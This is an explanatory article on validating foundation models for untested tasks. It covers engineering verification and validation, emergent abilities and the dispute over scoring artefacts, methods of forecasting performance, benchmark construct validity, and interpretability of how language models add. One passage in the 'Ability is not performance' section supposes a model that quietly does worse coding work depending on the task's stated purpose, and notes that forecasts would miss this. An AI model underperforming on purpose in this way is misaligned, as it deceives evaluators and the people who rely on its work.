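# Interpretability and validation of foundation models on tasks they were not trained for

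## Foundation models, emergent abilities and what it means to validate a model

A foundation model is a large neural network trained once on broad data. Its developers or other people then use it for many different tasks, either directly or after adapting it. The best-known examples are language models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next word in a text, and people used it to translate, answer questions and add numbers. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete on its own but supports whatever others build on it, and they added that nobody yet knew how reliable that foundation was.

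Foundation models can do many kinds of tasks because of how they are trained. Many older AI systems learned from examples that people had labelled for one purpose, such as photographs tagged with the objects in them. A foundation model usually learns by self-supervision, in which the training program hides part of the data, such as a word in a sentence, and the network fills it in. Nobody has to label the data, so the training set can be enormous. This exercise is useful mostly for whatever else the network learns by doing it.

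The same approach works on data other than text. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (Hallin, 2025) describes OmniJet-α, a model of jets, the narrow sprays of particles that fly out of a collision. Its developers first trained it on simulated jets to predict the next particle in a sequence, then trained it further on a smaller labelled set (fine-tuning) to sort jets by type. It sorted them better than an identical network without the first round of training, most clearly when labelled examples were scarce. Definitions of "foundation model" vary. Hallin counts any model whose early training improves a later task, while the National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) lists massive scale and emergent capabilities among the key traits.

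An emergent ability is one that larger models show and smaller ones do not, and that nobody explicitly trained for. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, give three-digit addition as an example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, got almost nothing right on an arithmetic test that included it, and scores rose sharply at that size. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or partly a product of how they score the answers. For validation, the lack of explicit training matters more than the jump. If nobody trained the model to add, nobody had a reason to specify in advance what correct addition involves, or to test for it. An unseen task is a use for which developers neither trained nor tested a model before someone tried it.

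### How engineers and regulators check a model

Engineers who simulate reactors and aircraft had to decide when to trust their simulations long before foundation models existed. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) explains the terms they settled on, using a falling bowling ball as its running example.

Verification means checking that a program obeys its specification, which for a simulation is a set of equations. A ball dropped from height h under gravity g, without air resistance, lands after √(2h/g) seconds, so verification compares the program's answer with that formula and needs no experiment. Validation means gathering evidence that a model's outputs match reality well enough for a stated use, which in this case requires dropping a ball and timing its fall. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how wrong a prediction may be and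 what causes the error. If the timing of each drop is uncertain by about ±0.2 seconds, that error affects the estimate of g and therefore every prediction.

Suppose, as the National Research Council does, that the tower is only 60 metres high and the question is how long the ball would take to fall 100 metres. Suppose also that g is known only to lie between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, so the formula gives anything from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. Timed drops from 10 to 50 metres narrow the range for g, and a 60-metre drop, held back as a test, agrees with the prediction. The model now gives a tight range for 100 metres, but the appropriate level of confidence in that range "remains hard to quantify in any formal manner", because no ball has fallen that far and air resistance grows with speed.

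A harder version of the puzzle adds drops of a basketball and a baseball, and the task is to make a prediction for a softball. The softball's size and density are between those of the other balls, but its surface is different. The National Research Council leaves open how much uncertainty this difference should add. A model's domain of applicability, as engineers call it, is the range of conditions in which the evidence for the model applies. They have no rigorous general way to draw its boundary. The problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows, because with many parameters almost any new case lies outside the region that past measurements enclose.

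Medical regulators make a model's intended use explicit by defining its context of use, which is the question, population and conditions for which someone means to rely on the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) applies this idea to simulations. In a webinar on the guidance, the FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan used the example of a metal implant, for which "Is the device safe?" is too broad and must be narrowed to a question such as "Will it resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial load we expect?" The context of use then states which simulated quantities help to answer that question and whether bench tests support them. The evidence should be stronger where the decision depends heavily on the model or where a wrong decision could injure someone.

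In practice, validating a model means specifying its use, sampling cases from that use, and comparing the model's output with measurements. This is easiest in weather forecasting, because a new measurement arrives every day. The National Research Council compares two ways of forecasting daily high temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma. On 90% of days, the rule "tomorrow will be like today" came within 14°F of the actual high, while the National Weather Service came within 6°F. The rule is a baseline, a simple method that a model must beat before its score counts as evidence of skill.

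IDx-DR, a single-purpose medical device, is an example of this validation process at its strictest. The software detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It takes images from one model of camera and returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in twelve months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the test that led the FDA to authorize it. Investigators enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics, and compared the software's results with those of expert graders who had more detailed images. They decided beforehand that the software had to correctly identify more than 85% of people with the disease and more than 82.5% of those without it. It correctly identified 87.2% and 90.7%, respectively.

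The University of Iowa (2018) gave the raw counts, which yield slightly different percentages. The system was correct for 173 of 198 people with the disease and 556 of 621 without it. The first percentage depends only on those 198 people, so even a trial of this size left a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The evidence also applies to only one version of the software. When the developer moved from version 2.0 to 2.3, it tested both kinds of accuracy again by comparing the two versions, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of the regulatory summary. The work needed to validate such a system has not fallen much since. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three studies with more than 1,200 patients to validate another system on the same question.

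### Why the recipe does not carry over

IDx-DR's developer knew what question the system had to answer before designing the trial, whereas users of a foundation model often choose the question after training has ended. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that methods of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification like those for traditional simulation "do not exist for, or map directly onto, foundation models". Each of the three presents a different difficulty.

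Verification needs a specification. A programmer can check that the training code trains a network to predict the next word, but this does not show whether the network can add, because nothing in the code specifies addition. The problem is more serious in physics. A conventional solver has conservation of energy and mass written into its equations, whereas a standard foundation model has no such constraint and may produce a flow of water in which some of the water disappears. Randomness in training and differences between computers can also change the output for the same input.

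A model is validated for a particular use, and a foundation model may have many. The National Academies describe a model that is used for coolant flow in a reactor and then, with little retraining, for mapping geographic risks. Evidence that it models coolant flow well does not obviously apply to its risk maps.

Quantifying uncertainty requires identifying where errors come from. In the bowling ball example, they came from timing and g. A foundation model's errors may come from undocumented errors in its training data, or from new inputs that differ systematically from that data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. It also matters whether errors occur independently or together. The National Research Council illustrates this with a stockpile of weapons, each with a 10% chance of failing. If theıfailures come from a factory that turns out 10% duds, most of the stockpile works. If they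 come from a 10% chance that the science behind the design is wrong, all the weapons fail together. Foundation models are prone to the second kind of failure because, as Bommasani and colleagues warned, every product that adapts a model inherits its flaws.

The National Academies committee considered these models suitable now for exploratory science and for advice, but wanted roles such as controlling a reactor to wait for new methods of assurance, with a staged path to deployment. This judgement applies to high-stakes physical science, where mature simulation codes set a demanding standard of comparison, while a chatbot that drafts letters can meet a lower standard.

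The committee also concluded that AI for science "will demand more and different physical experiments". A fast model can stand in for costly laboratory work, but it can also make many predictions in new regimes, and each of these has to be checked by experiment. The National Academies also indicate how the experiments might differ. A model can fit the historical records of a power plant and still fail when an operator changes a setting, so a good test has to intervene in the system as well as observe it.

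### The argument for a heavier burden

The case that emergence raises the demands on validation has four steps.

1. Validation is always relative to a use.
2. The uses of a foundation model are open-ended, and people discover many of them after training.
3. Success on tested tasks does not settle how the model will do on untested ones.
4. So anyone who relies on the model for an untested task needs either a new test or some other ground for trust.

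Validation is relative to a use, which is part of its standard definition and which few people would dispute. For example, a simulation may correctly predict the average stress in a metal part but not the maximum stress, which determines whether the part breaks.

Most foundation models, as companies now offer them, have open-ended uses. Wei and colleagues thought it likely that nobody knew the full range of tasks that language models could perform from a prompt. A company can avoid this problem by restricting its model to one use, one input format and two possible answers. It can then validate the model as a single-purpose device, but it loses the generality that made the model attractive.

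The argument depends on the claim about untested tasks, which is easy to overstate. Success on one task is usually some evidence about another. For example, a model that reliably adds three-digit numbers can probably add two-digit ones. The claim is only that such evidence is not conclusive, because how closely two tasks are connected inside a particular network also has to be investigated. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Models that detected the disease in chest X-rays had excellent benchmark scores, but DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that they often relied on features particular to a hospital, such as medical devices visible in the image. This shortcut worked on X-rays from the same hospitals, but there was no reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

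The X-ray case is also an example of interpretability, the set of methods for finding out how a model arrives at its outputs by examining its internals or testing how its behaviour changes. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, can reveal a shortcut that is not visible in the model's score.

Emergence makes validation harder in two ways. First, developers have to discover what a foundation model can do before they know what to test, whereas developers of ordinary software write each function on purpose and so at least have a list. Second, if small models lack an ability altogether, developers cannot study its failures cheaply on a small model before building the large one.

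### People and ordinary software also go beyond their tests

An obvious objection is that it seems unfair to hold foundation models to this standard, since nothing else meets it. We trust doctors even though medical exams cover only a small fraction of what they will meet in practice, and we trust spreadsheet programs even though no one has tested them on every possible table.

Nobody tests every use of anything, but we trust spreadsheets and doctors for reasons other than the tests. A programmer can read a spreadsheet's source code, and the rule for adding a column is the same for columns that nobody has tried. Physics codes have a similar advantage, because the laws in their equations hold well beyond the conditions of any one experiment. With doctors, we know from long experience of other people roughly which human abilities come together, and that someone who passes the exam is unlikely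 to invent a patient's test results.

That experience does not transfer safely to AI. The National Academies observe that AI systems can outperform people in many ways and also "fail in ways a human likely never would". Language models had done well enough on the bar exam to support claims that they could pass it, and a person who passes usually won't make up court cases. Yet when Dahl and colleagues asked language models verifiable questions about US federal cases in 2024, ChatGPT-4 gave fabricated answers to 58% of them, as Biecek and colleagues report. Models have improved greatly since, so the figure is out of date, but a higher exam score still would not justify inferring that a model is reliable in legal work.

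This reply has a limit, though, because the difference between people and models is partly that we have less experience with models, and that can change. If researchers learn which abilities go together in language models, a good score on one task could come to support trust in another, much as it does for doctors.

### How many tests it would take

The most direct way to validate a model on an unseen task is to test it on that task. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases drawn independently from the task is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, where it is about 4.95%. A tester who sees no failures in 299 trials can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

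That number is for one use, so fifty uses need 14,950 trials. A provider that replaces its model four times a year and repeats the trials each time needs nearly 60,000 a year. The National Academies would require new qualification after any change to the data or the model, at least for high-consequence systems such as fusion control.

These numbers are on the low side. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim. Showing a failure rate below 0.1%, which is still high for many medical purposes, takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Testing each of fifty uses to 95% confidence also leaves much less than 95% confidence that all fifty results hold. To reach 95% for the whole set, a cautious tester would run 688 trials per use, or 34,400 in all.

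Whether this is a lot depends on the task. A computer can grade 15,000 sums in moments, but fifty trials on the scale of the IDx-DR study would need 45,000 patients. Money does not solve every problem, because the formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. For retinal screening in primary care, investigators can enrol people who come to clinics. For "whatever people will ask next year" there is no population to sample, and 299 variations on one question provide far less evidence than 299 different questions.

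### Grounds for trust

Someone who wants to rely on a foundation model for an unseen task has five kinds of ground available, and can combine them.

The simplest approach is to test the model on the new use, which has the drawback just described. The next unseen task would still be untested.

It takes less work to forecast a model's performance on a task from its scores on other tasks, or from the scores of smaller models. This works to the extent that scores vary together in a regular way, so such a forecast would miss an ability that appears abruptly.

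A third ground for trusting a model on untested inputs is understanding how it works. If researchers could show that a network adds numbers by a procedure that is correct for all numbers, they would have reason to trust its answers to sums nobody has tried. But the explanation has to be true and cover what the network does on new inputs as well as old ones.

Users can also correct the model's predictions with a few measurements. The National Research Council gives the example of a simulation whose results are always 10% too low, which an engineer can fix by adding 10%. A handful of experiments may be enough to find such an error, and the correction works as long as the error keeps the same pattern.

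Finally, it is sometimes possible to check each output. A computer program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so the reliability of the model that wrote it hardly matters. No such program exists for checking what a chatbot tells a patient about chest pain.

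## Abilities that appear with scale in language models, and attempts to forecast them

Forecasting works only if abilities grow in a regular way, and in 2022 many seemed not to. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power, and Wei and colleagues noted that this pattern holds over more than seven orders of magnitude. But on dozens of tasks, models did about as well as random guessing until they reached a certain size, beyond which their scores rose well above chance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, credits Wei and colleagues with a list of 137 such abilities.

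A task that models fail at every size tested may still be solved by a larger model. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers suspected the design of the network or its training objective, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and 540 billion parameters.

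Size was not the only factor, and an ability could appear at different sizes in different families of models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, both larger models, scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

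Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump in ability with scale often comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the grader gives a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

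| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model whose p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 has improved a lot, but its score has only reached 11%. The much smaller rise from 0.9 to 0.99 takes the score from 35% to 90%. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.5 the model gets about one answer in 1,024 right, so it has a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, which would make it appear to lack the ability completely.

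The same argument links the score to the loss. If the loss per token is ℓ, the model gets one token right with probability e^(−ℓ) and k tokens in a row with probability e^(−kℓ). Suppose the smallest model in a family gets each token right with probability 0.5, and the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size. Successive models would then score 0.1%, 3%, 18% and 42% on ten-token answers, without any abrupt change inside the models.

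Real scores fit this picture reasonably well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per digit rises steeply, but not from zero. The calculation is only illustrative, because a model may not write a number one digit at a time.

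Multiple-choice tests have a sharper version of the problem, because a grader typically gives full marks if the model puts the most probability on the right option and nothing otherwise. With two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 49% scores zero and a model that gives it 51% scores one. The Brier score avoids this jump. For a question with two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, so these two models would get 0.26 and 0.24, where lower is better.

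Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. In one, they gave four sizes of GPT-3 two kinds of arithmetic problem, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they counted only fully correct answers but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

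"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks from which many of the claimed abilities came. More than 92% of those claims depended on one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one for multiple-choice questions and one for exact text matches. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score instead. The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One of these networks improved steadily at classifying handwritten characters, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers scored it on classifying several in a row correctly.

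BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 families of models, which makes about 88,000 combinations. Someone who looks through that many graphs will find some jumps in performance by chance.

### What survives the critique

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

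However, strict scoring is often appropriate. Someone who asks for a sum needs every digit to be correct, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. For that person, the table's last column is the relevant one, and it shows performance going from nearly useless to fairly reliable over a small range of p. The smooth underlying quantity helps only if someone has measured it and knows how it relates to success.

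Both conditions are hard to meet. To measure p, a researcher needs questions from the task with known answers, and nobody has these for a task that nobody has thought of. Small errors in per-token accuracy also produce large errors in the predicted success rate. For an answer 100 tokens long, a per-token accuracy of 0.99 gives a 37% chance of getting every token right, while 0.995 gives 61%, so a forecast that is off by half a percentage point in per-token accuracy is off by 24 points in the success rate. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. An early mistake in a calculation usually makes the later steps wrong too.

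Some jumps also persist under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models scored on two large collections of exam questions as their training progressed. One of the collections was MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Performance improved sharply only once the loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy, the probability given to the right option and the Brier score. The paper proposes defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt changes in small models that appear simultaneously in several continuous metrics, including measures of word length and vocabulary.

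*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a smooth curve can also mislead, because a measure means little without a baseline suited to the task. Suppose that a model's probability for the right option on a four-option question rises smoothly from 10% to 20%. The model has improved, but it is still below the 25% expected from random guessing.

So the critique refutes the claim that a jump in a score proves an abrupt change inside the model. It does much less to address the practical worry that testing a small model may be of little use for predicting what a larger one will do for its users.

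### An objection to the word "emergence"

Both sides of this dispute use "emergent" in a way that Krakauer and colleagues reject. They argue that in the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when it allows a new, shorter description of a system that predicts the system's behaviour without following all its parts. For example, an engineer can work out how water flows through a pipe from the water's pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. A jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. An unfinished computer program may go from useless to working when someone writes the last loop, without any emergent property appearing.

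Training makes it harder to establish that a language model's abilities are emergent. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms interact, and nobody arranged the atoms to get that result. Training, however, adjusts a language model's billions of parameters to fit text that is already full of arithmetic, arguments and facts, so the model's abilities may simply be what training put there. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that nobody can show emergence from a model's answers alone, and that researchers also have to find a compact structure inside the model that produces those answers.

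Krakauer and colleagues applied the definition strictly to OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers had found that the network formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like the sort of compact description the definition requires. But another study described the same representation as a large bag of heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues thought there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves.

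This is a reasonable point about terminology, but validation is still a problem, because a better name for an ability does not make a model's answers more reliable on a task nobody has tested. The objection does make it worth finding out whether a network has learned a compact general procedure or a collection of special cases. Only the general procedure would be a reason to trust the network on untested inputs, and researchers have to study its internals to tell which it has learned.

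### Forecasting a larger model

People use "forecasting" for two problems. A developer may want to predict how a model that does not exist yet will do on a familiar test, while a user may want to predict how an existing model will do on a task nobody has tested it on. Most research has addressed the developer's problem.

In the oldest approach, a developer trains several small models, plots their loss against the computing power each one used, and extends a fitted curve to the planned model. This can work very well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth.

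Most users care about success on the task more than loss, so the developer also needs a curve that connects the two. Wei and colleagues tried this for six of their jumps. The loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat, which fits Schaeffer's explanation, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Later work suggests that scores rise once the loss falls below a threshold. Such a threshold could provide the connection, but developers would have to locate it separately for each task, using models that have already crossed it.

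Another method uses the published scores of many models, and so avoids the cost of training new ones. Ruan and colleagues proposed it in 2024:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.
2. Compress each model's scores into a few numbers with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions in which the models differ most.
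3. Fit a curve that relates those few numbers to performance on the task of interest, using models that have already attempted it.
4. Use the curve to predict how other models will do.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a weakness in the second step. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so the most important of the compressed numbers largely reflects size. The technique also treats every difference between scores as real, although some differences come from mislabelled answers and other noise. Kearns built an alternative in which size affects a model's abilities, and those abilities affect its scores with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues. This is evidence that noise matters, but it doesn't show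 that the predictions are accurate enough to replace a test.

A third method uses fine-tuning to bring the jump forward. In 2024, Snell and colleagues took small models that could not do a task and trained them further on examples of it. The ability then appeared in weaker models, and with more examples it appeared in even weaker ones. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the case with almost no examples to estimate when an ordinary model would acquire the ability. On four standard benchmarks, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would succeed.

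That is useful to a company planning its next model, but fine-tuning needs examples of the task, so somebody must already have chosen the task and collected data for it. A user who has just thought of a new use for a chatbot doesn't have those examples or a family of small models to train.

### Forecasting an unseen task

Someone who wants to use a model on a new task needs a way to compare that task with old ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this by rating what each question requires and matching the ratings to what a model can do. The final version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

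The method begins with 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Some cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning or working with quantities, and others cover knowledge of fields such as natural science. Two rate how unusual a question is and how long it takes to complete, which can make it harder without requiring more thought or knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with written instructions and examples for every level.

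GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then used these instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions and settled on a common rating. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

Next, the researchers gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate at each level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 is therefore unreliable on level-4 questions, since it fails about half of them.

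For example, Zhou and colleagues rated a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek at 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has demands of only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, so the model should do well, and it gets 90.5% right. Typical questions in OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model gets 13.3% right.

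For exact forecasts, the researchers trained a separate program for each model. It predicts the probability that the model will answer a question correctly from the question's 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two alternatives that use the question's text. One is a Llama language model from Meta, fine-tuned to predict success, and the other uses a simple numerical summary of the words.

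To test these predictors, they held back some questions, then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Predictor | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
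|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but their advantage grows as the questions become less familiar, which is what someone facing an unseen task needs. Using a model's average score as the prediction would give 0.5 in every column, because it assigns the same probability to every question.

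The forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities were close to how often the model was right. The average gap between the two was about 1 percentage point on known tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. For the fine-tuned Llama model, the gap grew from 4 to 12 points.

An AUROC of 0.75 means that the predictor misorders one in four pairs of a positive and a negative case. That is accurate enough to decide which of several models should receive a question, or to send doubtful cases to a person, but answers that could injure someone still need checking.

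The forecasts also lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and are the models that matter most now. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, AUROC fell from 0.853 on known tasks to 0.710, compared with a fall from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Models have become far more capable since o1, so the shortage is worse today, and the scales will need higher levels. All the questions were also in text and had answers that a grader could mark, so a benchmark held back from this collection is a milder test than a new job in a hospital or laboratory.

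### Whether a test measures what its name says

A forecast from benchmark scores assumes that the benchmarks measure something that carries over to other tasks. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they cannot observe a trait such as conscientiousness directly and have to infer it from questionnaire answers. They say a test has construct validity if it measures the trait or ability it is meant to measure.

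The eye-screening system described earlier largely avoided this issue because its developers tested it on the job it was going to do. But when a company reports that a foundation model scored 90% on a mathematics benchmark, hardly anyone cares about those particular questions. As Kearns says, people want to know whether the system can do mathematics, because they may want it to file their taxes or teach their children.

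A model's score can misrepresent its ability in several ways. The training data may have included the questions, so that the model has memorized the answers. A multiple-choice format may let it guess. Kearns also cites studies in which changing the names in arithmetic problems, which should make no difference, shifted models' scores considerably.

A test score can also understate a model's ability. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise that contains ten simple additions and earns a mark only if all of them are right. The exercise is much harder than a single addition but requires no more arithmetic skill, just as a ten-token answer is harder to get right than a one-token answer.

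Zhou and colleagues used their ratings to check what each benchmark demands against two conditions. A benchmark should include a good range of difficulty in the ability it claims to measure, which they define as an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. It should also demand little of anything else, with an average below 2 on every other scale. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions.

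MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but its questions varied mainly in how much searching through text they required. TimeQA is supposed to test reasoning about time, but its questions varied mostly in how much everyday knowledge they required. The DeepSeek model scored slightly lower on GPQA, a set of science questions, than on the easier problems in OlymMATH (59.1% against 61.8%). GPQA demands less reasoning but a lot of scientific knowledge, so treating both scores as measures of reasoning would lead to the wrong conclusion.

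The cut-offs of 2 and 1 are a matter of choice, and more benchmarks would pass under more lenient ones. People and GPT-4o could also agree on a rating and both be wrong about what makes a question hard for a machine. The success of the forecasts is some evidence against this, since ratings unrelated to difficulty would not predict which questions a model gets wrong.

### Ability is not performance

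Zhou and colleagues distinguish a model's ability from its performance, which also depends on the questions. They estimated the ability of a large Llama model at 4.3 in knowledge of natural science, and the model scored 62% on 3,785 questions that mainly required that knowledge. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the score to below 40% but would not change the model's ability.

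A model can also have an ability and not fully use it. Suppose a model did worse work on a coding task when the instructions gave one purpose for it rather than another, and nothing in its answers revealed the difference. The forecasting methods above would probably miss this gap, because they predict success from a model's size, its past scores or the task's difficulty, and both versions of the task would be equally difficult.

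## How a language model adds numbers, and how it says it does

Addition is a good test of whether a network has learned a general procedure or a collection of special cases. Nobody programmed addition into language models, every problem has one right answer, and most people know how to do it by hand.

### Locating the answer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Attention heads update these lists by copying information from one token to another, and blocks of artificial neurons, known as MLPs, update them by processing each token separately.

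A linear probe is a simple program that tries to read a particular fact from the activations. If h is the list of activations, the probe computes a weighted sum w·h + b for each possible answer, with different weights for each, and picks the answer with the highest total. Researchers fit the weights on some problems and test the probe on others. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes to pick among 1,000 possible answers as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved problems such as 226 − 68. The probes could reliably read the right answer only at the end of the prompt and only from layer 16 onward, which suggests that the model assembles its answer in the second half of the network.

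A probe shows that the activations contain a fact, but not that the model uses it. For example, the activations may reveal what language the prompt is in, which has nothing to do with the sum. Researchers have to intervene in the model's computation to find out what it uses.

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find which components mattered. They ran the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved the activations of a single component. Then they ran it on 226 − 68 and inserted the saved activations at the same place. If the model's answer moved away from 158 and towards 38, that component mattered. Few attention heads had much effect, while most of the MLPs did. The researchers then kept the important components and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. The components they kept, which they call a circuit, preserved 96% of the model's performance,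 measured by the score it gave to the right answer. They used only problems that the model had solved, so the 96% doesn't cover its mistakes.

### A bag of partial rules

In the later layers of that circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the right answers. One of these is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to different patterns in the input, such as one of the two numbers falling within a certain range.

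These rules can give the answer only in combination. Suppose one neuron promotes numbers from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those from 140 to 165. Then 158 is the only number that all three promote.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. They counted a neuron as a match if the problems that activated it overlapped with those the rule covers by more than 60%, so a stricter threshold would have given a lower figure. They concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorizing every sum or following a general algorithm. They found similar results in three other models. The rules developed gradually during training and explained most of the model's correct answers even early on, so there was no sign of a general method suddenly replacing an earlier one.

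### Tracing 36 + 59

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for sparse features, which are directions in the network's activity that tend to represent one thing and are inactive most of the time.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic extracted such features. The team trained a second network to reproduce the output of the original model's MLPs, with a penalty for using many features at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the second network had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average. The team then labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them.

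An attribution graph shows how the active features influence each other on one prompt. Each arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight of the connection. A feature with an activity of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the next feature, which becomes active if the contributions it receives add up to more than a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential part of the graph. This typically removes 90% of the features and other nodes, and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

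Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to 36 + 59 and found that the model uses separate paths at the same time. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

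The last-digit path relies on something like a memorized addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues give a neat argument for why it needs one. Before the threshold applies, a feature that reads two numbers directly has an input of the form f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c, with one contribution from each number and a constant. It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

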